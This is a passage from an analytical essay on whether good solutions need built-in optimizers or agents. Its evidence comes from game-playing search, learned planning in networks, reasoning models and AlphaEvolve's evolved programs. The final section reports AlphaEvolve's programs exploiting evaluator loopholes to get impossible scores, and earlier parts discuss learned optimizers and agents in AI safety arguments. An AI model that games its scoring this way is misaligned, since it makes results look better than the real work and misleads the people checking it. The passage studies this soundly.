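People can build agents out of bounded tools, as Bengio and colleagues' example of repeated questions shows. Drexler concedes that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study further which conditions keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. But he argues that a system made of many agents need not behave like one agent with one goal. For example, if one service negotiates for the buyer and another for the seller, the system as a whole has no goal of raising or lowering the price.

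This is a good reply to the idea that a collection of services will turn into an agent on its own. It doesn't cover the case where someone deliberately connects the services in a loop that keeps requesting the next step towards a single goal. By Gwern's reasoning, a good enough agent of this kind could always match the separate tools by only giving advice. Whether it does better than people using the tools depends on how quickly the work needs decisions and how much harm the agent's mistakes do.

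Research needs such decisions constantly, because choosing each experiment is one. Even the Scientist AI compares possible experiments by an objective, expected information gain, when it makes suggestions. That objective isn't enough to choose well. Suppose one experiment costs £1 million and yields one bit of information, and another costs £10,000 and yields half a bit. The better choice depends on what the information is for, so whoever chooses has to keep the larger goal in mind. The British government research agency ARIA (2026) describes an AI scientist with a separate component, the Director, that picks the most useful hypothesis to test next.

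Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of tests to people. So does Zitnik (2026) in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, where AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Human choice works well for clinical trials, but a committee can't approve thousands of tests a day in an automated laboratory. The best solution there would include a program that chooses the tests, though the program need not affect anything outside the laboratory.

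A system that answers any question can also be asked to design an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another copy of the Scientist AI could withhold answers that are likely to cause harm. But a user can get an agent as the answer without asking about agents. Suppose a government asks how likely each of five plans is to stop an epidemic. If one plan is to switch on an agent, and it has a 90 per cent chance of working while the next best plan has 60, an honest system will report that. Training the system to have no stake in the outcome ensures that it doesn't rank the agent first for its own gain, but the agent will still rank first because it is the plan most likely to work.

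The Scientist AI is therefore compatible with Armstrong's claim that the best plan usually builds an agent. Drexler's model and the argument by Barak and Edelman do challenge that claim, because they give reasons why people with good tools might do nearly as well. In the epidemic example, the dispute is about whether the gap between 90 and 60 per cent would exist.

### Dividing a goal into checkable parts

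People with bounded tools can match an agent only if someone can divide the open-ended goal into parts and check each result. In TheoPhysEval, physicists had done the dividing before the test began. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, current agents often propose uninteresting problems. The agents are also poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, so human experts have still had to set the direction.

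Checking an answer can be difficult even when it is a number. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of physics problems, notes that in theoretical physics a correct number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. Of its problems, 63 involve deriving published results and 43 involve working out what happens when the theory's conditions change. In TheoPhysEval, some of the experts' own answers were wrong, and the experts discovered this only because Astra's answers differed from theirs. Zitnik contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

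Parts can also pass their own checks and still not work together. The molecule that best blocks the health agency's target protein might be impossible to manufacture, and the easiest one to manufacture might not reach the right organ. Someone has to notice this and send the work back with new instructions, which requires understanding the whole goal. The agency's staff can handle this if it happens a few times a year. But if every result changes what all the other services should do, coordinating them becomes most of the work, and the agency has the most to gain from giving that job to a program.

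## Evidence from games and trained networks

In games, engineers can directly measure how much a program's internal search improves its play by switching the search off and having both versions play the same opponents. They usually report the result as Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

### Playing with the search switched off

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network rates each possible move and estimates who is winning. The search looks ahead along promising moves, runs the network on each new position and uses the estimates to decide which lines of play to explore next. The program then plays a move the search explored heavily.

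In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, using a search to choose the moves. With the search and five seconds per move on a machine with four of Google's AI chips, the program reached a rating of 5,185. Its neural network alone, playing whichever move it rated highest, reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 200,000. The network alone was still only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used a search and 176 graphics processors.

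In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the results of a chess engine's search. They had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to do this.

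The largest transformer in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" was rated 2,299 in a tournament among programs, while Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2,711. The transformer solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent. Memorization can't explain the transformer's results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

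The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence, since online ratings are well above in-person ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

The phrase "without search" is also a slight overstatement. The transformer scores every legal move, about 30 per turn, and the program plays the highest-scoring one, which amounts to a search one move deep. In games against people and bots, the program sometimes played aimlessly when several moves looked certain to win, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them.

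*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, stronger network whose design reflects how chess pieces move. On a scale that keeps the DeepMind transformer at 2,299, it rates 2,374 when it picks a move in a single pass, which takes about a fiftieth of the computation the DeepMind transformer needs for a move. It rates 2,466 when it looks one move ahead and scores every legal move. It then plays about as well as AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which rated 2,470 in the DeepMind tournament with a search of 400 simulated lines per move.

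However, Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had searched 600 positions per move, so the searching happened before the network was delivered. The strongest programs still search during play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444 on a standard computer chess list. Putting the new network inside Leela raised the full program's rating by more than 100 points, so better precomputation also improved the search.

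### Why the gap depends on training

A search improves play only when it replaces the network's first choice with a better move. Suppose the first choice agrees with a long search in 60 per cent of positions early in training and in 90 per cent later. The search can then help in 10 per cent of positions, down from 40 per cent. A better network also guides the search better, so its ratings with and without search both rise, but the gap between them tends to shrink.

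In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and tested it at several search budgets. *CHSM8* (2026) gives figures for another small chess model, ChessLFM, whose search takes about 30 times as long per move as its network alone.

| Player | Without search | With search | Search per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
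| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | 566 |
| Braun's network | 1,658 | 2,456 | 100 simulations | 798 |
| Braun's network | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations | 1,593 |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 0.76 seconds | 314 |

The ratings come from different sets of opponents, so the gains are only roughly comparable. AlphaZero and Leela played in the same tournament with the same search budget, and Leela, which had the stronger network, gained less from it. Braun's briefly trained network gained about 800 points from its first 100 simulations. The next three tenfold increases in search added 469, 189 and 137 points.

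A weak network doesn't always gain much from search, because the search relies on the network's estimates of who is winning. *CHSM8*'s figures for ChessLFM are one example. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a tree search of 100 simulations raised one transformer's rating from 1,075 to 1,186 and another's from 1,467 to only 1,469. The same study includes a network trained to predict future positions along with its next move. Without a separate search program, this network beat the first transformer by 653 points, and by 542 when that transformer used tree search.

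### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much each one searched during play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the run-time computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search examined only a single position.

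Jones had expected run time to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that run-time and training computation traded off so evenly. He explains this with the idea behind Hubinger's toy model, that a search handles one position at a time while training has to cover them all.

Whether extra training saves money depends on how much people use the program. Suppose training costs £1,000 and running all the games ever played will cost £5,000. Ten times the training would cut the running cost to about £330, but the total would rise from £6,000 to about £10,300. If running the games would cost £50,000, the total would fall from £51,000 to about £13,300. At Jones's rate, a tenfold increase in training saves money once running costs exceed about ten times the original cost of training.

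His best networks play about as well as a program that plays 9×9 Hex perfectly, so training could replace nearly all of the search during play. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If that continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 one. Training also used a search that examined 64 positions per move, so the exchange rate applies to moving search into training, and a network that never had a search to learn from might do worse.

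### Poker on a laptop

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, search during play replaced a far larger amount of precomputation. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, built a poker program called Modicum. It stores a rough strategy for the whole game, which took 700 core hours to compute (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour), and computes a more precise strategy for the current situation as it plays.

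Modicum played two champion programs that only look up stored strategies. Baby Tartanian8 had needed about 2 million core hours, nearly 3,000 times as many as Modicum, and 18 terabytes of memory. Slumbot had needed about 250,000 core hours. Modicum averaged 20 seconds per hand on an ordinary four-core processor. The scores below are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
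|---|---|---|
| Stored strategy only | −57 | −11 |
| Simple search | −10 | −1 |
| Improved search | +6 | +11 |

The winning margins are small (6 ± 5 and 11 ± 9), but the saving in computation is very large. One advantage of searching is that it can respond to the exact bet an opponent makes. A stored strategy covers only certain bet sizes, so it might have to treat a bet of $150 as if it were $200.

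The simple search stops partway through the game and assumes that the opponent will follow a fixed strategy from there. Brown and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever somebody plays scissors. The best strategy is rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against an opponent who always uses this mix, every choice earns zero on average, so the search could play rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper. The improved search lets the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops.

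The poker programs that beat leading professionals also searched during play. Brown reports in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* that Libratus took 3 million core hours to train in 2017 and ran on 1,200 cores. Pluribus, which won at six-player poker in 2019, cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 cores.

### A network that learned to plan

Engineers wrote the search in all these programs. The best evidence on whether training alone can produce search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

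In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a planning program. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal activity from one step to the next. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), showing the network the first image ten times before it moved raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 per cent. Heuristics that only match a position to a move would gain nothing from the extra passes. But this is weak evidence of search on its own, because a network might also need several passes to work out what its heuristics recommend.

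*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that giving the network extra computation steps before it moved helped most on levels with long solutions. Without them, the network sometimes pushed a box too early and made the level unsolvable. The benefit of the extra steps did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on the same level, so the network probably works differently from A*.

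*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded the network's plans. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, which way the player would later move and which way it would push a box. When they held the player still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, the decoded plans improved in every layer of the network. When they altered the activity to represent a different route, the network tended to take that route, so the decoded plans were a cause of its behaviour.

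*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traced part of the mechanism. Some parts of the network represent moves in particular directions, and others extend these moves into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When paths conflict, the network keeps the one with stronger activity. This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a learned optimizer, since the network builds possible routes and keeps those that score well. Its objective is still very narrow, and these studies give no evidence that it plans about anything except boxes.

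### Looking ahead in chess

The evidence on chess is less complete. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with its tree search switched off. They chose puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without looking ahead. They then replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly different position and measured how much this hurt its choice of move. Replacing the activity at squares where pieces would land later in the best line had unusually large effects. A simple classifier could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

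Leela's network seems to use information about the particular moves that would follow a knight sacrifice, whereas a network with only heuristics might just recognize that such sacrifices often work in positions of a certain type. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

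Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles where the network finds the winning move in its middle layers and then drops it. The look-ahead still worked, but learned preferences overrode it. Miłosz and colleagues found that when a newer Leela network got a puzzle wrong, the winning move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time. A version they trained only on puzzles got better at them but lost about 260 rating points in full games. Puzzles are therefore a poor guide to how much of the network's overall strength comes from looking ahead.

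Leela's network learned by predicting the choices of a tree search, so its ability to look ahead is less surprising than the Sokoban network's. Looking ahead is also unusually useful in both games, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge for chess.

### Language models that reason before they answer

Language models can also use more computation at run time by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12 per cent of the problems. The first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length, solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, and choosing from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent.

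The rise from 12 to 74 per cent reflects both longer reasoning and extra training. The rise from 74 to 93 per cent came entirely from run-time computation, since the model was the same. A procedure that scores 1,000 attempts and chooses the best is plainly an optimizer.

Noam Brown, who built Modicum and now works at OpenAI, argued in a 2026 interview that a single score per model no longer makes sense (*A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk). He recommends plotting performance against the cost of running the model. This matters for safety tests, because a model that seems harmless with $10 of computation per question may be more capable with $1,000.

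His interviewer, Francois Chaubard, objected that a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow sorting method, would never discover the much faster merge sort. Brown agreed, but replied that if broader training gives a model even a small chance of finding merge sort, it will eventually find it over many attempts, and it is easy to check that the new method is faster. His argument applies only to problems whose solutions are easy to test.

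Newer models can also reach some answers without writing any reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested models on fairly easy math problems and required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME contestant three and a half minutes, and the problem length at which models succeed half the time had been doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt had the model estimate how long people would take. As in Hex, further training replaces some of the run-time computation, though here mostly for short problems. A model that answers immediately may still have searched, because a network can plan in its internal activity, as the Sokoban network does.

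Specialized training can beat long reasoning by a general model. *CHSM8* gives a rating of 2,354 for QUEEN, a language model that reasons about its chess moves. In the same study, DeepMind's chess transformers, which score the legal moves without searching further, rate between 2,403 and 2,584. Language models can also play reasonably well by predicting only the next move, as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct does. Ruoss and colleagues rated it at 1,755 against other programs.

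### What games have that most problems lack

Three features of chess favour run-time search. A chess program has the exact rules, so each move it simulates has the same effect as it would in a real game. The result of a game is unambiguous. Positions also rarely repeat after the opening, so stored answers help less.

Even in chess, search works less well when the program misjudges positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated one side almost certain to win. The other side had built a fortress, a defence that can't be broken, and the game ended in a draw. A network without search put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent. Such mistakes are likely to be more common in medicine or business, where the program has to guess the rules as well as the value of each situation.

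Games also never allow a static solution, because the opponent's moves are unknown until play. A drug can be a static solution, so the 2,130 rating points that search added to AlphaGo Zero are not evidence that the best drug contains a search.

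## Evidence from programs written by automated search

Detecting a plan inside a neural network takes delicate experiments, but anyone who reads code can see whether a program searches. Researchers now use language models to write many programs for a task and keep the best, so they can look for optimizers by reading the code of the programs they keep.

### How the programs evolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch pairs a language model with an evaluator, a fixed piece of code that runs a program and scores the result. The model receives a few of the best programs so far and writes a variation on them, which the system keeps if it scores well. This cycle can repeat millions of times. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), FunSearch found better rules than the classical ones for packing items into bins. It also built large cap sets, which are sets of points with no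 three in a line.

FunSearch evolves only a small part of each program. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) applies it to a puzzle about dividing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into a few classes, so that no class contains two different numbers and their sum. With two classes, the numbers 1 to 8 can be split into {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, but 9 then fits in neither, because 1 + 8 = 9 and 3 + 6 = 9. The researchers supplied a fixed solver that chooses a class for each number, and FunSearch evolves only a short rule for which class the solver should try first.

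*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which uses stronger language models. FunSearch evolves 10 to 20 lines of code and must score each version within about 20 minutes, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and spend hours testing each version. AlphaEvolve's programs therefore have room for a complete search algorithm.

In both systems the language model normally writes each version in a single reply. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses an agent that runs its own experiments between scorings. This strengthens the optimizer that searches for programs, but it doesn't put an optimizer into the resulting program.

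### Search mode and generalizer mode

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most of the problems were to find the best object of some kind, such as the tightest packing of 11 hexagons into a larger one.

An ordinary search for an object such as a packing starts with a random one and keeps making small changes that improve it. Evolving programs that build the object has an advantage, because many of the best objects have short descriptions in code and most of the mediocre ones don't. But calling a language model takes far longer than testing one packing, so an ordinary search can test millions of packings in the time it takes to write a few programs.

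Search mode gets around this by evolving programs that search. Each program runs for a fixed time, 100 seconds in the paper's example, and is scored by the best object it finds. One call to the language model can lead to millions of quick tests. Each new program starts from the best object found so far. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to score best later, so the final object is often the work of several programs in sequence.

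In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, a program has to produce a construction for every size of the problem and is scored on its average over a range of sizes. One test was the old puzzle of how far a stack of *n* blocks can lean over the edge of a table. AlphaEvolve wrote a correct program within one or two rounds, then rewrote it to compute the known formula directly, without comparing alternatives. The formula is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* block lengths, so with four blocks the top one can stick out by 1.04 lengths.

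### What each mode won

The finite field Kakeya problem is set in a space whose coordinates are the remainders after division by a prime *p*. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional set with *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. The first two terms match the best earlier result, and the last is a slight improvement.

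The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a reasoning system, which proved that the construction works and derived the formula for its size. Another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that a computer can check line by line. In four and five dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found slightly smaller sets, but the researchers had to check those proofs by hand. Each result is a formula and a proof, so it is static.

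Nikodym sets are closely related to Kakeya sets. A Nikodym set contains, for every point in the space, a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that used complicated surfaces, which Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers simplified it by hand, added some random choices and got a set that beat the best known one. In a two-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a particular smaller size was possible, and then it reached that size.

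The best-known success of an evolved search is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that takes fewer and also works recursively, by treating a large matrix as a 4×4 arrangement of blocks. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts with a rough method and improves it by many small adjustments. After 15 rounds of changes, the program found a method that takes 48 multiplications. Applied recursively to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this method takes about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million.

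The evolved program was an elaborate optimizer. It added random noise on a schedule and used penalties to push the numbers towards whole and half values. But anyone who multiplies matrices uses only the recipe it produced, a fixed list of which sums to multiply and how to combine the products.

### Symmetric and irregular objects

Novikov and colleagues hypothesize that if the best object is highly symmetric, it is better to evolve a constructor, a program that outputs the object directly, because constructors for symmetric objects tend to be short. If the best object is irregular, they expect a tailored search to do better. This is the earlier argument from compression, applied to mathematical objects. A program can describe 100 points on a circle in one line, but 100 scattered points have no short description.

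Georgiev and colleagues tried both modes on some of the same problems, though not to test this hypothesis. One problem was to slide *n* thin triangles, each pointing in a different direction, along a line until they covered as little area as possible. Within 5 to 10 rounds, search mode beat the best known rule, by the mathematician Uri Keich, with visibly irregular arrangements. In generalizer mode, the researchers asked for readable programs that avoid black-box optimization. These did worse than Keich's rule for large *n*, and improved only when the researchers offered the rule as a starting point. This fits the hypothesis, since the best arrangements for one size looked irregular and the only good rule for all sizes had a strong pattern.

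In the other comparison, search mode did worse than generalizer mode. The task was to build sequences of numbers that prove as large a lower bound as possible on a constant whose exact value is already known (about 1.5675). Search mode reached 1.5080. Generalizer mode quickly reached about 1.5 with evenly spaced numbers and got to about 1.533 with short repeating patterns, but it beat search mode only after the researchers gave hints from earlier work.

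Search mode also did well on problems where the best objects seem to have no pattern. In one, the best function AlphaEvolve found has 50,000 steps of uneven height. It raised a known bound from 0.889 to 0.961 (the maximum possible is 1). Georgiev and colleagues think this irregularity is one reason traditional methods had struggled.

Some of the hardest objects to find are almost symmetric. One problem is to choose as many points as possible in a 64×64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The record was 110, and other researchers had spent months looking for a set of 112. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement probably had two approximate lines of symmetry, which might not cross exactly in the middle of the grid. In search mode, it found a set of 112 after a few days. A program that built only perfectly symmetric sets could have missed this arrangement,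 and a search without the hint would have had far more possibilities to cover.

A search can also find symmetric objects. When asked to spread 12 points as far apart as possible on a sphere, AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement, the corners of a regular icosahedron. But its record packing of 11 hexagons was not quite symmetric, and a person, Johann Schellhorn, noticed this and refined it. The cases fit the hypothesis loosely. The runs differed in hints and running time as well as in the symmetry of the answer, so we can't tell from them how much symmetry matters by itself.

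Even when search mode performs better, its result can be used without running a search. Each of the 112 points in the grid takes 12 bits to write down, six for its row and six for its column, so the whole arrangement fits in 168 bytes. That is about two lines of code, much shorter than any practical program for finding the arrangement.

### Optimizers that nobody asked for

The researchers told AlphaEvolve to write search procedures, so the success of search mode doesn't show that optimizers appear on their own. They had first asked for a mathematical object directly, and switched because the results were poor. This is good evidence that a program that searches can find better objects when testing each one takes little compute. It is much weaker evidence about what a good solution contains, because the solution they wanted was the object itself, such as a packing, and not the program that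 found it.

Cases where nobody asked for an optimizer are more informative. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve minimal instructions to find two functions that make a certain ratio, taken from an inequality about pairs of functions, as large as possible. AlphaEvolve proposed two standard bell curves, then gave them adjustable heights and widths, and then added a loop that tunes these numbers before returning the functions. It did this consistently, and the loop used gradient descent in most runs. The best curves have an exact formula, so a program without a loop could have done just as well, but the loop made it unnecessary to work out that formula.

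A better example of a solution that may need its optimizer comes from the problem of placing *N* electric charges on a sphere so that the energy of their mutual repulsion is as low as possible. Exact answers are known only for *N* up to 6 and for *N* = 12. Georgiev and colleagues asked for fast, short and readable programs and scored them on 21 sizes, from 4 charges to 500. Most of the evolved programs spread the charges over the sphere and then improved their positions for a few steps, for example by gradient descent or by small random changes. The researchers wanted the program itself, so the optimizer is part of the solution.

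A program for the charges problem has to handle every size, so no stored list of answers can be complete, and nobody has found a formula for the best positions. The optimizer in these programs is still very limited, because it adjusts points on an imaginary sphere for a few steps and stops.

*RadonBench* (2026) is a set of geometry problems for comparing search methods. Its evolutionary method starts from a program that returns nothing, so any search technique in the winning programs must come from evolution, not from the researchers. But each program can call a geometry routine up to 1,000 times, which favors programs that try many options.

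The most agent-like programs came from a guessing game that Georgiev and colleagues designed. Each program could earn 1,000 units by identifying a hidden mathematical function. It could pay 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, 10 units to query a language model that had access to the function, or 10 units to query a second language model that did not. The game ended after five wrong guesses. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that queried the first model about properties such as whether the function was periodic. They then sent all the answers to the second model, prompted it to write a search program for that function, and ran the code it returned.

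This closely resembles the script in Veedrac's paperclip story, since one model writes code that a program then runs without anyone reading it. The evolved programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped, but they beat programs that could not call a language model, because the facts about each function become available only during play and the optimizing cannot be finished beforehand. However, the researchers supplied the language models and expected good play to require asking questions, so the agents did not arise unprompted. Systems that automatically design AI agents are even weaker evidence, because their users asked for agents.

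### A formula for Google's data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns a constant stream of computing jobs to machines in the company's data centres. Poor assignments waste capacity, because a machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if most of its processors are idle. For each job, Borg first finds the machines that can run it. It then scores them and, leaving aside some other considerations, chooses the one with the highest score.

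Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the scoring rule, starting from the one already in use. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory, the evolved rule is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job would take similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 16 processors and 16 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.125 and 0.5 and the score is about −4.9. Placing the job there would leave 14 processors but only 8 gigabytes free.

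The evaluator was a simulator that used past records of Google's jobs and machines. The rule beat the existing one on recent records that had not been used to evolve it, and Google then introduced it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

Novikov and colleagues chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have stored the policy in a neural network. They report that the evolved code performed better and is easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can work out why a job went to a particular machine with a calculator.

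The scheduler does contain an optimizer, since Borg compares machines and picks one. But it makes one comparison per job and doesn't consider which jobs might arrive next, although the problem is open-ended and conditions keep changing. A program that planned ahead might do even better, and the comparisons with the old rule and with reinforcement learning don't rule that out. They do show that a four-term formula can be a very strong solution to a problem that seems to call for planning.

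Another of Google's rules replaces a search at run time. To multiply large matrices quickly, Google's chips divide them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers can use a program to search for a good size, but they must interrupt their work to repeat the search whenever the shape changes. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that gives a tile size for any shape. On average, it made an important operation 23 per cent faster than the rule written by human experts did, and it cut the time needed to train Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. The 23 per cent speedup is relative to the experts' rule, so a new search for each shape might still find better tiles, though it would be less convenient.

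A later announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes similar results. One is a better rule for deciding when a database should merge its stored files, which reduced the extra data the database writes by 20 per cent. Another is an unusual fixed circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. The announcement is a company's list of its successes, so it can't show how often the best answer is a rule or a fixed design, but it does show that such answers are common enough to be worth a great deal of money.

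### A hard problem with a fixed procedure as its answer

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns with cable at the lowest total cost, and knows the price of a cable between each pair. Ten towns have 45 possible cables and 100 million possible networks that connect every town without a loop. The cheapest such network is called a minimum spanning tree, and a program can find it without comparing whole networks. For any group of towns, the cheapest cable leading out of the group always belongs to a cheapest network, so the program can choose one cable at a time and never reconsider.

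The open question was how fast a program could do this. Every method has to look at each possible cable at least once, so the best conceivable running time grows in proportion to the number of cables. Researchers reached this speed in 1995 with a method that makes random choices, but for decades nobody could reach it without them. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) gives a method that does. According to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

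This problem is hard, and the request left the method open. The solution follows the same fixed procedure for every network. It is an optimizer in the narrow sense that a linear-program solver is, because it compares prices and returns the cheapest network, as the problem asked. It is not an agent, and its only effect is its output. No other method can do better by more than a constant factor, so this is also a rare case where the best possible solution is known.

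As a defender of Armstrong's argument could point out, the best plan for obtaining the algorithm seems to have been to put a powerful AI system to work on it. But a telephone company that uses the algorithm to plan its cables gets no part of that AI system.

The earlier record, a method that Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published in 2002, contains an optimizer that searches for better methods. It first uses brute force to find the fastest way of handling each possible tiny network, stores the results in a table, and then applies the table to pieces of the large network. Despite this search, the method follows fixed instructions and finishes. It is provably as fast as any method without random choices can be, although nobody could calculate its exact speed.

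### Programs that exploit the evaluator

All these results depend on the evaluator rewarding the right thing. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, the goal was to find a function with certain properties. Their evaluator estimated each function's score by numerical integration, which samples the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing extremely irregular functions for which these estimates were wrong and impossibly high. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a general tendency for the search to stall or exploit loopholes in the evaluator unless the score improves smoothly as programs get better.

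Another exploit appeared in a problem about networks of nodes and links. The task was to find the smallest possible number of triangles for every possible density of links. Each program supplied 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted as points on a chart and joined with straight lines. The score was based on the area under these lines, where smaller was better. The true boundary bulges upwards in places, so a straight line across a bulge passes through combinations that no network can have. The evolved program spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area was smaller than that of the perfect answer.

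No legitimate program could have matched that score, however long it searched, because the score was better than a perfect answer would get. The winning program didn't need to search, since a fixed list of well-chosen points is enough. Once the researchers replaced the straight lines with lines that never fall below the true boundary, AlphaEvolve found the correct curve.

An experiment with a logic puzzle ended the same way. Three guards stand in front of three doors, with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind them. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third answers truthfully only about the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time. It averaged only $83, compared with $70 for choosing at random, because cheap language models played the guards and often got confused by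 questions of the form "if I asked you this, would you say yes?"

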